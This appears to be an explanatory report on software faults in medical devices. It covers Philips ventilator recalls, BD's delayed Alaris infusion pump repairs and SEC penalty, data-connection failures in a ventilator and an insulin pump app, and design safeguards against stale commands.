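In July 2024 Philips Respironics told customers not to operate its Trilogy Evo ventilators, which people use in hospitals and at home, until they had installed new software. The FDA's *Ventilator Software Correction* lists more than a dozen problems. The screen could show more oxygen than the patient was receiving. Errors in how the software compensated its flow readings could make volume measurements inaccurate. False warnings of a power loss or an empty battery could lead to treatment stopping. The list also includes stalled motors and confusing translations.

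The FDA reported nine injuries and one death for the whole correction. It did not link them to particular faults, so the figures don't show how many people the software harmed. The correction also covered problems outside the software. For example, dust and other debris could collect on the internal flow sensor, and Philips now required an approved filter to keep it out.

### How a nebuliser changes the volume

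In March 2026 Philips began another recall of the Trilogy Evo family, this time partly over nebulisers, which turn liquid medicine into a mist for the patient to inhale. *Philips Respironics Trilogy EV300, Software Version 1.05.15.00* (2026), a copy of the FDA's recall record, lists 113,717 units. The FDA classified the recall as Class I.

A pneumatic nebuliser makes its mist with compressed gas, which joins the breath after it has left the ventilator. If the nebuliser adds 6 litres a minute, or 100 millilitres a second, and the ventilator does not allow for the extra gas, a patient set to receive 500 millilitres in a one-second breath would receive 600. A small child set to receive 100 millilitres in the same time would receive 200. This may be why Philips restricted pneumatic nebulisers according to their flow rate and the size of the breath. The Hamilton-C3 avoids the problem in newborns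 by disabling pneumatic nebulisation for them.

Non-pneumatic nebulisers, such as those with a vibrating mesh, add droplets without a stream of gas, but they can still disturb the volume in a less obvious way. Many patients on a Trilogy use a "passive" circuit, a single tube with a deliberate leak through which exhaled air escapes, so the ventilator has to estimate how much of its output reaches the lungs. Philips Respironics explained in a letter to customers, *UPDATED* (2026), that droplets change the airflow and make this estimate wrong. The patient then receives too little air, and the screen does not show the shortfall.

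Suppose the user sets 500 millilitres and the program estimates a leak of 100, so the machine sends out 600. If 200 millilitres actually escape, the patient receives 400 while the screen shows 500. The error comes from a calculation that assumes ordinary gas in the tube. Replacing the flow sensor would not help, because it may have measured the 600 correctly.

Mist can also travel back into the ventilator and settle on the internal flow sensor, where the deposit distorts the readings over time. Philips warned that this could lead to excessive volumes, too little oxygen or a complete failure of the machine. The volumes would be excessive if the sensor read low. The contamination remains until someone replaces the sensor, whereas, according to the FDA's *Ventilator Correction* notice for the Trilogy, errors from added gas or droplets should end when the nebuliser treatment does.

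Philips knew of three complaints about non-pneumatic nebulisers, one of which involved a minor injury. Two complaints specifically linked sensor contamination to a nebuliser. When Philips searched all its complaints from the product's launch to July 2024 for matching symptoms, it found 928 in which the flow sensor might not have worked properly, including three that involved serious injuries.

The gap between two and 928 shows that a manufacturer may learn little from the causes that users name. A nurse can report a wrong volume or a failed machine, but would have to take the ventilator apart to see deposits on a sensor. The larger number is also uncertain, because the same symptoms could have other causes. The three serious injuries among the 928 are probably the same three that the FDA reports for the whole 2026 recall. They may also overlap with the nine injuries from the 2024 correction,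 which also covered sensor contamination, so adding the totals could count some patients twice.

### A correction that can stop the ventilator

The 2026 software checks for drift in the flow sensor's readings. As the drift approaches a critical value, the ventilator sounds an alarm to request service. If the drift passes that value, the ventilator sounds a more serious alarm and stops delivering treatment. The software also compares two internal pressure sensors, because a mismatch may be another sign of contamination.

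Philips thus made a previously unnoticed error detectable, but the ventilator may now stop as a result. This is a reasonable choice if the earlier alarm gives staff time to replace the ventilator. For a patient at home with no spare machine, inaccurate breaths might be less dangerous than none. Setting the critical value is therefore a medical decision as well as an engineering one. Philips's letter does not give the value or the expected time between the two alarms.

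The 2020 edition of the international ventilator standard, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 13450 (Part 2/Sec12)* (2023), requires that no single fault disable both a control function and its monitoring without anyone detecting the loss. The Hamilton-C3 manual recommends additional, independent monitoring in case the built-in monitoring malfunctions. For instance, a separate carbon dioxide monitor may show that a patient is breathing out too little even if the ventilator displays a normal volume.

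Philips's March letter prohibited non-pneumatic nebulisers, but on 24 April the company allowed them again, provided that users placed them correctly in the tubing. The new software was already available by then, and its on-screen guidance mentioned only pneumatic nebulisers, so customers had to learn from a letter that the same placement instructions applied to both types. The FDA said that non-pneumatic nebulisers had not affected performance in two kinds of adult circuit in available tests, but that clinicians should expect possible errors with passive circuits in certain modes.

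### How late is a late alarm?

The 2026 recall also covered the obstruction alarm, which warns of a blocked tube, valve or filter. Philips gave the time limit for the alarm as two breath cycles or five seconds, and said that in certain modes the alarm could be "delayed by up to four (4) breaths".

The 2020 standard allows an alarm delay of two respiratory cycles or 5 seconds, "whichever is greater", a phrase that Philips and the FDA left out. At 12 breaths a minute, each cycle lasts 5 seconds, so the limit is 10 seconds. An alarm that sounds after four breaths, or 20 seconds, takes twice as long as the standard permits. Above 24 breaths a minute, two cycles take less than 5 seconds, so the 5-second limit applies.

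The length of the delay is ambiguous as well. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Philips Respironics Trilogy Evo* (2026) states that the alarm "may take up to four breaths", which suggests four breaths in total. Philips's wording could also mean four breaths beyond the limit.

| Breaths a minute | Limit in the 2020 standard | Alarm after four breaths | Alarm four breaths after the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
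| 12 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 30 | 5 seconds | 8 seconds | 13 seconds |

Philips cited the 2011 edition of the standard and a 2015 standard for home ventilators, so the exact wording that applied to the Trilogy may differ.

The alarm also helps protect the lungs. Under the 2020 standard, the ventilator must lower the airway pressure within one breath cycle once the obstruction alarm condition occurs. If the program releases the pressure only after this alarm, a late alarm also delays the release.

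### "No risk" and Class I

Philips concluded that the late alarm "does not result in any risk to patients" because other medium- and high-priority alarms would sound during an obstruction, and because it had attributed no reported injury or complaint to the delay.

Other alarms do offer some protection. The 2020 standard requires a high-pressure alarm to respond within 200 milliseconds, so a blockage that raises the pressure should trigger a warning well before the obstruction alarm. But in modes where the ventilator holds the pressure at a target, the main sign of a blockage may be too little airflow, and the patient then depends on a volume alarm. Philips's 2024 correction covered errors in the high and low tidal volume alarms in one mode. A machine without that update might have had problems with both the obstruction alarm and its backup.

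The lack of reports is weaker evidence. Staff who find a blocked tube will clear it and are unlikely to know whether the alarm started after 10 seconds or 20. If the patient came to harm, whoever reported it would probably blame the obstruction.

The FDA's Class I label is hard to reconcile with "no risk". The agency gave the alarm its own recall record, also in Class I, with late timing as the only stated reason. However, the March letter covered three problems, and the record's summary of it includes the more dangerous nebuliser faults, which could have influenced the classification. The FDA did not publish its reasoning, so it is unclear how serious it considered the delay by itself.

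Philips's claim that there is no risk is overstated, because the extra seconds add to the time staff need to reach the patient. The other alarms are a good reason to think the added danger is usually small. Philips would need to publish tests showing which alarms sound, and when, for each kind of blockage in each mode to settle the question.

Philips first notified hospitals of the problem on 5 June 2024, when it referred them to the instructions for use and promised a software update. The update it required in July 2024 corrected errors associated with the obstruction alarm, among many other things, so a hospital that installed it could reasonably have believed that the problem was fixed. The software that corrected the timing came with the recall of March 2026, about 21 months after the first notice.

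## The Alaris infusion pump: software changed after regulators cleared it

Hospitals using the Alaris infusion pump waited even longer for a repair than Philips's customers did. The manufacturer, BD, had prepared new software for the pump's low-battery alarm in the month it warned hospitals of the fault, but it did not offer them a repair until more than four and a half years later.

Most of what the public knows about this delay comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator that investigated whether BD had misled investors about the pump. Its order, *In the Matter of Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2024), draws on testimony and on BD's own notes of its meetings with the FDA. BD settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC focused mainly on what investors should have known, and its order gives little detail about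 the software.

### When small changes add up

Under US rules, a manufacturer needs new clearance before it sells a cleared device with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) treats any software change as a design change, even if the manufacturer calls it a bug fix, patch or "tweak". Many such changes need no new clearance, but the manufacturer must still assess, approve and document each one.

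Improvements can require clearance too. The FDA considers a new application likely to be necessary when a manufacturer changes its software to reduce a known risk or because patients have been hurt. A correction made in a recall may also need clearance if it alters the device, but generally not if it only restores the original specifications.

In slides on the rule, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version that the agency most recently cleared. Suppose a company makes an alarm 1 decibel quieter in each of six updates. Nobody would notice any single change, but together they halve the sound pressure. If the company compared each version only with the one before, it would never find a significant change.

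The FDA can choose not to act against a device that lacks the required clearance. The agency calls this "enforcement discretion", and a manufacturer can ask for it in advance.

### A pump already under a court order

In August 2006 the US government seized Signature Edition pumps, an older model from the company that also made the Alaris System. The pumps had the "key bounce" keypad defect, which the FDA had warned could cause serious harm or death. In February 2007 the company agreed to a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The decree covered only the Signature Edition.

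FDA inspectors examined the company's work on the Alaris System in early 2008. The government alleged poor manufacturing controls and a failure to report corrections and adverse events. The *Amended Consent Decree for Condemnation and Permanent Injunction* (2009) extended the court's order to the Alaris, and the company again made no admission. The decree required an independent expert to review, among other things, how the company validated changes to the pump's software. It also gave the FDA power to order the company to stop making or distributing its pumps.

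BD took on these obligations when it acquired the business in 2015. The Alaris later contributed about 10 per cent of BD's profits.

### The missing history

In 2016 regulatory experts in the BD unit responsible for the Alaris concluded that the accumulated software changes required new clearance. The unit began an application in June but soon found that it lacked the necessary data. According to the SEC, its records of how the software had been developed and changed over time had significant gaps.

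Reconstructing that history would have delayed some new features that the unit wanted to sell, so in October 2017 it applied for clearance of those features alone. The FDA replied that before it could start a substantive review, it needed to know what the earlier changes were, what data supported them and why BD had never submitted them. BD could not supply this in time and withdrew the application in June 2018. It told the FDA that it would work on a new application covering the earlier changes. It did not tell the FDA that its own experts had decided two years before that those changes needed clearance.

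BD kept selling the pump. A hospital that looked up the Alaris at this time would have found an August 2014 clearance, but BD had since changed the software in ways it could not fully document.

The SEC found that by December 2018, BD's senior executives had heard about the 2016 conclusion. They had also heard that the unit had a history of avoiding the FDA and clearance applications and showed its regulatory experts too little respect.

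### The alarm that stayed silent

The Alaris has a central part, called the PC unit, that holds the screen and battery and can power up to four attached modules. Each module can run its own infusion. When the battery gets low, the PC unit should sound an alarm so that someone can plug it in.

In November 2016 BD warned hospitals that the alarm sometimes failed to sound before the battery ran out. When the battery ran out, all the infusions on that unit stopped together. The danger was greatest away from a wall socket, for example while staff moved a patient who depended on a continuous drug.

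The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Alaris* (2017) lists 575,221 affected units in the United States and gives the cause of the Class II recall as "use error". That is a strange description of this fault, since a nurse cannot respond to an alarm that never sounds. BD recalled the pump again in 2020 for this and four other problems. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall BD Alaris System with Guardrails Suite MX* (2020) lists that recall as Class I and gives the cause as "device design".

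BD's experts had planned a software repair from the start and concluded that it needed new clearance. BD included the repair in the software it submitted for clearance in 2017, but later withdrew the application. This left both the pumps already in hospitals and the new ones BD was still selling without the repair. Hospitals had only the advice in the recall letter, which by 2020 amounted to keeping the pump plugged in whenever possible.

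### The error code that delayed infusions

BD sent hospitals a second warning in June 2017. In certain circumstances, the pump spontaneously generated a system error code, which could interrupt an infusion or delay its start. BD had included the software fix for this fault in the same application, so the fix did not proceed when BD withdrew the application.

The 2020 recall record describes what is apparently the same fault as error 255, which left users unable to edit the pump's settings. BD advised staff who saw the error while a patient was receiving a critical drug to let the infusion continue and quickly fetch another pump, or to restart and reprogram the PC unit. To change the dose at that moment, a nurse had to use a second pump or interrupt the infusion.

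### Thirty-seven serious flaws

BD was tracking over 160 software flaws by January 2019 and over 200 by August. A long list is not unusual for a large program, and many of the flaws may have been trivial, but BD's experts placed more than 25 in the category with the greatest potential harm to patients. The category reflects how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is.

In August 2019 the FDA also reported that the end-of-infusion alarm was too quiet and that BD had given it medium priority when it should have been high. If a critical drug runs out and nobody responds, the patient could die.

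BD presented a plan in October. It would release new software within months to repair most of the flaws, visit hospitals over three and a half years to update about two million pumps, and apply for clearance in late 2020 or early 2021. It would keep selling the pump in the meantime. The FDA now learned of the hundreds of other flaws, including 37 in the most harmful category. BD argued that its internal assessment had found the pump safe despite these flaws, but the FDA disagreed with the assessment's method.

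On 31 October the FDA staff who oversaw the Alaris rejected the plan. They called the pump "violative" and said they could not allow BD to keep building its flaws into new pumps. BD asked whether it could submit only the most important safety repairs first. The staff refused to clear the device "piecemeal", because they knew of other safety issues.

BD stopped shipments immediately. In December it resumed them with an interim version of the software, 12.1.0, which omitted repairs that BD thought needed clearance, including the one for the low-battery alarm. The FDA found out in mid-January 2020 and objected, and BD stopped shipments again on 23 January. It announced the five-part recall on 4 February. The recall covered the low-battery alarm, the error code, the end-of-infusion alarm, delayed infusions, and mistakes users made when entering a drug concentration by hand.

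### The penalty

Throughout this period BD gave investors a milder account. On 5 November 2019, five days after the FDA's refusal, it told them it had paused shipments to make "upgrades" and "improvements". The FDA had already told BD that two of the alarm repairs, which BD had called "enhancements", were recall issues. When BD told investors on 6 February 2020 that it needed new clearance, its share price fell by about 12 per cent.

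BD paid a civil penalty of $175 million, according to the SEC's press release *Becton Dickinson to Pay $175 Million for Misleading Investors* (2024). It also had to hire an independent compliance consultant. The company called settlement the "right course of action", Reuters reported in *Becton Dickinson settles charges over infusion pump risks, SEC says* (2024).

The SEC penalized BD for misleading investors and for accounting failures, such as not recording the expected cost of the recall. BD had estimated that cost at $59 million by late November 2019, about a third of what it later paid the SEC. In its order, the SEC made no finding that BD's software injured any particular patient.

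### Nine injuries per billion infusions

By the end of 2018, BD had received reports of more than 30 deaths or serious injuries that might have involved the battery alarm or the error code. It investigated further and by February 2020 had concluded that the two faults were potentially associated with 24 serious injuries and no deaths. The later figure is based on more information, but it is BD's own judgement, and a potential association does not show that the software caused the injuries.

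The FDA's public notice of the 2020 recall, as reproduced in MedWrench's *Becton Dickinson (BD) CareFusion 303 Inc. Recalls Alaris System Infusion Pumps* (2020), listed 55 injuries and one death. These larger totals cover all five problems in the recall, so they do not contradict BD's finding about two of them.

Over the same period, hospitals used about two million Alaris pumps to deliver roughly 2.7 billion infusions. The 24 serious injuries therefore amount to about nine per billion infusions. This is good evidence that the two faults rarely led to a reported injury. It would also have been a reason not to suddenly withdraw the pumps from hospitals that had no replacements.

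The rate does not prove that the pump was safe, because the count of 24 includes only injuries that somebody reported and linked to these faults. Staff who find a pump with a flat battery may well assume that a colleague forgot to plug it in. If hospitals reported only one such injury in ten, the true rate would be around 90 per billion.

Dividing by all 2.7 billion infusions is an even bigger problem, because most of them never depended on the low-battery alarm, which a pump does not need while it is plugged in. If one infusion in a thousand ran on the battery until it was nearly flat, the alarm would have mattered 2.7 million times, and 24 injuries would amount to about nine per million, a thousand times the original rate. The one in a thousand is only an illustration, and some of the 24 injuries involved the error code instead. But the average over all infusions clearly understates the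 risk to a patient whose pump is running on its battery.

An injury rate could not have settled BD's dispute with the FDA either, because the clearance rule applies to changes that could significantly affect safety, so that someone examines them before patients are hurt. The 24 injuries also concern only two faults, while BD was tracking more than 200.

### What the FDA cleared in 2023

BD submitted its full application on 23 April 2021, and the FDA cleared the pump 819 days later, on 21 July 2023, according to the FDA's 2023 database entry. BD's summary of the application, published by the FDA with its 2023 clearance letter, compares the pump with the version cleared in August 2014, so this one review had to cover almost nine years of changes.

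The tests listed in the summary include checks of the low-battery alarm, alarm volume and battery life. BD also inspected the software's code, analysed it with automated tools, and tested the software in parts and as a whole. There was no clinical trial. The summary doesn't give the test results, so a hospital can't tell how often or under what conditions BD tested the battery alarm.

The review also changed BD's accuracy specification. The 2014 specification for the main pump module allowed an error of 5 per cent either way at rates from 1 to 999 millilitres an hour. The new one allows delivery to fall as much as 19 per cent below the setting or rise 5.5 per cent above it. At a setting of 100 millilitres an hour, the permitted range went from 95–105 to 81–105.5. BD attributes the difference to better-defined test conditions that follow a newer standard. If so, the earlier figure described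 the pump under narrower conditions, and the pump has not become less accurate.

After clearance, the pumps already in hospitals still had to be fixed, and BD (2023) wrote to its customers that it would update or replace every device "over the coming years". BD's letter refers to software version 12.3, but the FDA's letter refers to version 12.1.2, so hospital staff who compared the two could reasonably have wondered which version the FDA had reviewed.

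The next application was much faster, taking 130 days according to 510k Database's *K243855 BD Alaris Infusion System with Guardrails Suite MX* (2025). A recently cleared version is a better starting point than one from nine years earlier, although the later application may just have contained fewer changes. The system still needed further corrections, including the one in 2025 for outdated programming requests.

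### Did the rules delay the repair, or did the missing evidence?

BD had a repair for the battery alarm in November 2016 but did not deliver it, because it believed the law required clearance first. On this account, a rule meant to protect patients left them with an alarm that did not sound. In October 2019, FDA staff turned down an application limited to the most important safety repairs, which gives the argument some support. BD's experts decided that the alarm repair needed clearance, though it might look like restoring the original specification, since the alarm was always supposed to sound. The SEC does not give the experts' reasons.

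But the rules gave BD more freedom than this account suggests. At the October meeting, the FDA treated the pumps already in hospitals differently from those BD wanted to sell. It asked when BD could repair the existing pumps, even where repairs needed clearance, in case it decided to allow those repairs early. On 29 July 2021, two years before clearance, BD told hospitals that version 12.1.2 was available to correct all five problems in the recall. BD (2020) had presented clearance as the way to a full repair. The FDA's notice does not list the error code among the problems in version 12.1.0, which suggests that BD had already repaired it by December 2019 without new clearance.

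The missing records explain more of the delay. Because of them, BD abandoned its first application in 2016 and withdrew its second in 2018. The FDA had good reason to ask for the records, because a reviewer cannot judge how a repair will affect a program without knowing what is in the program. BD's subsidiary should have had them anyway. US manufacturing rules require companies to document design changes whether or not the changes need clearance, and international standards call for similar control.

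Even if the records had been complete, BD would have had to wait for a review, perhaps for several months. Without the clearance rule, hospitals might have received the repair in early 2017, but BD would have been installing it in software whose history it could not reconstruct. The delay was therefore probably caused mostly by the lack of evidence and partly by the rule.

The FDA's role is harder to judge. It had known about the silent alarm since 2016, and the consent decree allowed it to order corrective action. BD promised in November 2018 to recall the pumps and repair the alarm. The SEC, whose case was about investors, did not examine whether the FDA could have obtained that promise sooner.

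## Failures caused by data connections

The Alaris low-battery alarm failed inside the pump itself, but the software that links a medical device to a patient record, a server or a phone can also make the device dangerous. Failures of this kind led to three recalls between 2021 and 2025, none of which involved an attacker. A ventilator stopped while sending data, an infusion pump received old instructions, and a phone app ran down an insulin pump's battery.

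### The ventilator that stopped while sending data

The bellavista 1000 and 1000e are hospital ventilators made by the Swiss company imtmedical, a subsidiary of the US company Vyaire Medical. An optional "Data Communication" feature let the ventilators exchange data with other systems through a port that could be set to HL7.

On 12 February 2021 imtmedical released version 6.0.1600.0 of the ventilator's software. By December the company had received reports of machines that stopped ventilating during clinical use. According to imtmedical's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021), the fault occurred only in machines that ran that version or a later one, had the Data Communication option, and had a port set to HL7. Tests with the port on another setting would therefore not have revealed it.

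The bellavista has one controller for the screen and another for ventilation. The failure ran as follows:

1. The ventilator sends HL7 data while it is delivering breaths. Several software tasks run at once and need memory.
2. The tasks come into conflict over the allocation of memory, and the ventilation controller's software stops.
3. The screen controller loses contact with the ventilation controller. The ventilator sounds a continuous high-priority alarm, Technical Failure 305, with the message "Communication to CFB disconnected". CFB is the manufacturer's abbreviation for the ventilation controller.
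4. The curves and numbers on the screen freeze.
5. The patient receives no breaths from the machine until someone restarts or replaces it.

The company did not explain the memory conflict further. One possibility is that outgoing messages took up memory that the ventilation task needed.

The alarm was loud, but a nurse could misread its message, "communication disconnected," as a network problem, and the frozen screen still showed plausible pressure and volume readings. The same alarm could also have causes that did not interrupt ventilation, so staff had to check the patient or a separate monitor to find out whether the breaths had stopped.

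Until a repair was ready, imtmedical told hospitals to switch the port away from HL7. The ventilator can store patient profiles that include the port setting, so staff also had to overwrite every profile that had HL7 enabled. Otherwise, the next user who chose one of those profiles would turn HL7 back on. Hospitals that had used HL7 to fill in the patient record presumably had to copy the readings by hand or find another connection.

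Vyaire Medical (2022) supported continued use of the ventilators with HL7 disabled, because the fault could not occur in that state. The argument is sound, since the ventilators did not need HL7 to deliver breaths.

The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall bellavista* (2022) lists the cause as "Software change control", meaning the manufacturer's procedures for managing changes to its software. The recall covered 4,189 units worldwide. Some of the recalled machines had been on sale for years before the February 2021 software, so a hospital could have made a working ventilator liable to stop by installing an update. Health Canada's *Bellavista Ventilator* recall notice files the problem under "premature failure", a term that fits a worn part better than a software fault.

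### No harm, or seven injuries

Vyaire announced the problem publicly on 4 February 2022 and said that "no patient harm has been reported related to this issue". The FDA's *Vyaire Medical Recalls bellavista 1000 and 1000e Series Ventilators* lists 18 complaints, seven injuries and no deaths for the recall, which covered 2,605 devices in the United States.

Neither Vyaire nor the FDA explained why their accounts differed. The injury reports may have arrived after the company's announcement. The two may also have disagreed about what counts as harm, for example when a patient's oxygen level fell briefly before a nurse took over with a resuscitator bag. A hospital that read only the announcement would have seen a milder account of a fault that the FDA put in Class I.

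As with the Hamilton recall, the complaints are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Only ventilators with HL7 switched on could fail this way, and the FDA did not publish how many there were.

### A prescription that arrives late

Sending messages was enough to cause the fault on the bellavista ventilator, regardless of their content. The 2025 Alaris correction concerned programming requests that could reach the pump after the treatment had changed.

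Two pieces of BD software handle these requests. The Infusion Adapter connects the pumps to the hospital's record system, and the Systems Manager connects to the pumps themselves. The FDA reported that hospitals using both could get a backlog of requests. BD's remedy was to update the adapter and remove duplicate Systems Manager software. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall BD Alaris Systems Manager* (2025) lists the cause as still under investigation by the company. It also describes the requests as going to the "progressive care unit", a type of ward. This is apparently a misreading of PCU, BD's abbreviation for the pump's PC unit.

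According to the user manual (BD, 2021), the nurse triggers a request by scanning the patient's wristband, the drug label and the barcode on the pump, then checks the settings on the screen and presses START. When the nurse hangs a new bag on a pump that is already running, the pump accepts the request only if the drug, its concentration, the dosing units and any patient weight match the current infusion. The rate can differ, because a new bag may properly come with a new rate.

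The following example is invented. The patient is receiving a drug from bags of 50 millilitres, and the rates are in millilitres an hour.

| Time | Event | Prescribed rate | Rate on the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A nurse scans the first bag, and the request for 40 gets stuck in the queue | 40 | Not started |
| 14:05 | Nothing has appeared on the pump, so she types in the settings and starts it | 40 | 40 |
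| 15:00 | A doctor lowers the rate after a blood test, and the nurse enters the change by hand | 16 | 16 |
| 15:30 | A second nurse takes over | 16 | 16 |
| 15:45 | He scans a replacement bag; his request joins the queue, and the 14:00 request reaches the pump | 16 | 16, with 40 on offer |

The old request passes the matching test because the drug, concentration, units and weight are all the same. The pump shows that the new bag changes the rate to 40 and displays the prompt "Accept rate change?" If the nurse presses Yes and then START, the new bag will empty in 75 minutes instead of just over three hours.

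He will catch the error if he compares the screen with the current order in the patient record, but he may miss it if he relies on a note from the start of the afternoon, when 40 was correct. The drug library probably won't flag the error, because a rate that was acceptable at 14:05 is likely to be within the same limits at 15:45.

The timing makes the mistake more likely, because the old request's message about a new bag appears at 15:45, just after he has scanned one. At 15:20, when nobody had scanned anything, the message would have looked wrong. His own request for 16 might reach the pump later and give him a second chance to notice, or it might stay in the queue.

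If the nurse presses No, the pump keeps its current rate but still takes the volume from the request, according to the manual. This makes no difference in the example, because both bags hold 50 millilitres. If the replacement held 100, the pump would treat the infusion as complete with half the bag remaining, unless the nurse corrected the volume before pressing START.

While hospitals waited for the repair, BD advised reviewing every setting before starting an infusion. The manual already required this, so the advice added no protection, although a warning about old requests may have made some nurses look more carefully.

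Switching the connection off would have brought back the typing errors it helps to prevent. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* reports that auto-programming reduced keystrokes by about 86 per cent. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* cites a 3-to-1 reduction in safety events reported by staff. Staff reports are a weak measure, because a nurse who accepts an outdated rate without noticing will not report it.

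### The phone app that drained an insulin pump

The t:slim X2 is an insulin pump from Tandem Diabetes Care. Users can see its readings in a phone app called t:connect and, on some phones, request an extra dose. The app supplements the pump's own screen and controls, and Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) tells users to rely on the pump if the phone loses its Bluetooth connection.

On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of the app for iPhones. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the app could crash, and the phone's operating system would automatically restart it. As this cycle repeated, the app and the pump exchanged far more Bluetooth messages than normal. Tandem's *Urgent Medical Device Correction Update* (2024) adds that the app could retrieve much more data than it needed each time.

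All this communication drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down earlier than its user expected and stop delivering insulin. Without insulin, blood sugar rises, and the patient can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition.

Each time the crashed app restarted, it drained some of the pump's battery. Restarting a crashed app is normally helpful, and on the phone it probably looked like a successful recovery.

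The pump gave a low-power alert and then an alarm before it shut down, but Tandem acknowledged that users might miss them at night. The phone was a poor backup because it passed on the pump's alarms only while the app was running, and the fault made the app crash.

As of 15 April 2024, the FDA listed 224 reported injuries and no deaths for a recall covering 85,863 copies of the app, or about 2.6 reported injuries per thousand copies roughly two months after the release. In August, Tandem reported 107 confirmed adverse events and two hospitalisations. In a letter to users, it attributed them to version 2.7.1, the first attempted repair, but in a press release three days later it attributed the 107 to the recall as a whole. Tandem counted any confirmed high blood sugar as an adverse event, while the FDA did not define an injury in its notice. Adding the two totals could therefore count some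 people twice, and Tandem's lower total does not show that the FDA's was too high.

The repair took several attempts. Tandem told users in March to install version 2.7.1, but in August it reported that some pumps were still losing power too quickly. For eleven days, until version 2.8.2 came out on 20 August, users could only follow advice to charge the pump daily, fill the battery before bed and carry backup supplies. On 9 October Tandem asked users to delete the app, reinstall the same version and reconnect it to the pump, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024). The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change", so an update had again introduced a fault into a product already in use.

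### Keeping treatment separate from communication

The bellavista and Tandem faults both suggest that treatment must continue when communication fails, and that communication must not be able to use up a resource that treatment needs. Communication used up memory on the bellavista and the battery on the Tandem insulin pump. The FDA had issued guidance on connected devices, *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2017), years before either recall.

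A designer can reserve a fixed amount of memory for the treatment task that no other task may use. Running communication on its own processor gives stronger protection. The treatment controller sends that processor a copy of its readings and continues without waiting for a reply. If the communication processor crashes, only that processor restarts, and the patient keeps receiving breaths.

Separate processors alone are not enough to protect ventilation from problems with data communication. The bellavista had different controllers for the screen and for ventilation, yet sending data could still stop the ventilation. The designer has to trace everything that communication and ventilation share, including memory, power, storage and processor time, and then test what happens when communication uses as much of each as it can.

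A battery is harder to divide, since a wearable pump has little room for a second one. The pump could limit how many requests it answers in an hour and turn off its radio when the charge falls to a set reserve. These measures might have protected Tandem's users even if nobody knew why the app was crashing, much as the independent circuits on the Therac-20 protected patients from an unknown software error.

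These protections have drawbacks. Reserved memory is idle most of the time, and a second processor adds cost, uses power and gives the manufacturer another program to maintain. A pump that turns off its radio to save power also stops sending alarms to the phone, which a parent in another room may be relying on. For most users, losing those alarms is probably not worse than losing some hours of insulin, provided the pump's own alarm is loud enough.

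Data connections also place a burden on hospitals, because staff must stay able to work without them. BD's manual requires staff to program pumps by hand if any part of the linked system fails, and nurses also do this in emergencies such as cardiac arrests. They get less practice as the connection becomes more reliable. This lack of practice is more serious when all of a hospital's systems go down at once.

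Separation would not have prevented the Alaris problem. In the invented example, the pump works and the infusion never stops, but the instruction is nearly two hours old when the network delivers it.

### Refusing old commands

*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* reviews machines that automatically adjust drugs for low blood pressure, and warns that outdated commands can remain in force. It calls for reliable timestamps, acknowledgement of each command and safe behaviour when communication fails. It also notes that the monitor, controller and pump may come from different companies that validated them separately. Unlike these machines, the Alaris requires a nurse's approval, but it needs similar protection because the nurse may not be able to tell how old a request is.

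The simplest protection is an age limit. Each request includes its creation time, and the pump rejects any request older than, say, five minutes. The 14:00 request in the example would be 105 minutes old when it arrived, so the nurse would never see it.

This works only if the clocks agree. If the pump's clock is ten minutes slow, a request that is 12 minutes old appears two minutes old, and the pump accepts it. If the clock is ten minutes fast, the pump refuses every request, even one sent a second ago. Hospitals would have to keep the clocks synchronised on all pumps, including those that have been in a cupboard or out of network range. Shortening the limit blocks more old requests but also rejects good ones when the network is slow.

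Numbering the requests in order would avoid the clock problem, since the pump could reject any request with a lower number than the last one it received. This would not have helped in the example, however, because the Alaris requires nurses to enter such adjustments by hand, so the change to 16 millilitres an hour never passed through the queue. The pump would have had no newer request to compare with the old one.

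A better rule for this case is to refuse any request created before the last change someone made at the pump. The nurse changed the rate at 15:00, so the pump would refuse the 14:00 request even if the age limit allowed it. The rule still needs synchronised clocks, and it misses orders that change after the request is created. For example, a nurse might scan a bag at 14:58 and the doctor might change the order at 14:59, before the request reaches the pump at 15:00. The request is two minutes old and nobody has changed the pump's settings since the scan, so it passes both checks with the wrong rate.

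To close that gap, the pump or its server would have to query the record system just before displaying the order, to confirm that it was still current. This check would add traffic to a network that may already be slow, and it cannot work when the connection is down. None of these measures can detect an order that was wrong when the doctor wrote it.

The pump can send an acknowledgement when it receives a request. If the record system gets no acknowledgement, it can cancel the request and prompt the nurse to start again. But the acknowledgement can get lost too. The system might then send a second copy of a request that had already arrived, so the pump must also detect duplicates.

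The nurse needs to know when the pump has rejected a request. According to BD's manual, error messages about failed requests appear in the record system, not on the pump. A nurse at the pump would see only that no settings had arrived. She would probably type them in herself, with the extra keystrokes that auto-programming was meant to remove.

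## How networked devices are secured

An age limit on requests protects an infusion pump from one that arrives late by accident, but not from a forged one, because the forger can give it any creation time. Securing a device means planning for people who interfere on purpose. This work continues for as long as hospitals use the device, since people keep finding vulnerabilities after it goes on sale.

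### What US law requires and what the FDA recommends

Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers seeking permission to sell a "cyber device" in the United States to show the FDA how they will keep it secure. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

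The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, treats devices with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a USB socket as able to connect, even if the manufacturer did not intend them to go online. A ventilator that technicians briefly connect to a laptop once a year could qualify.

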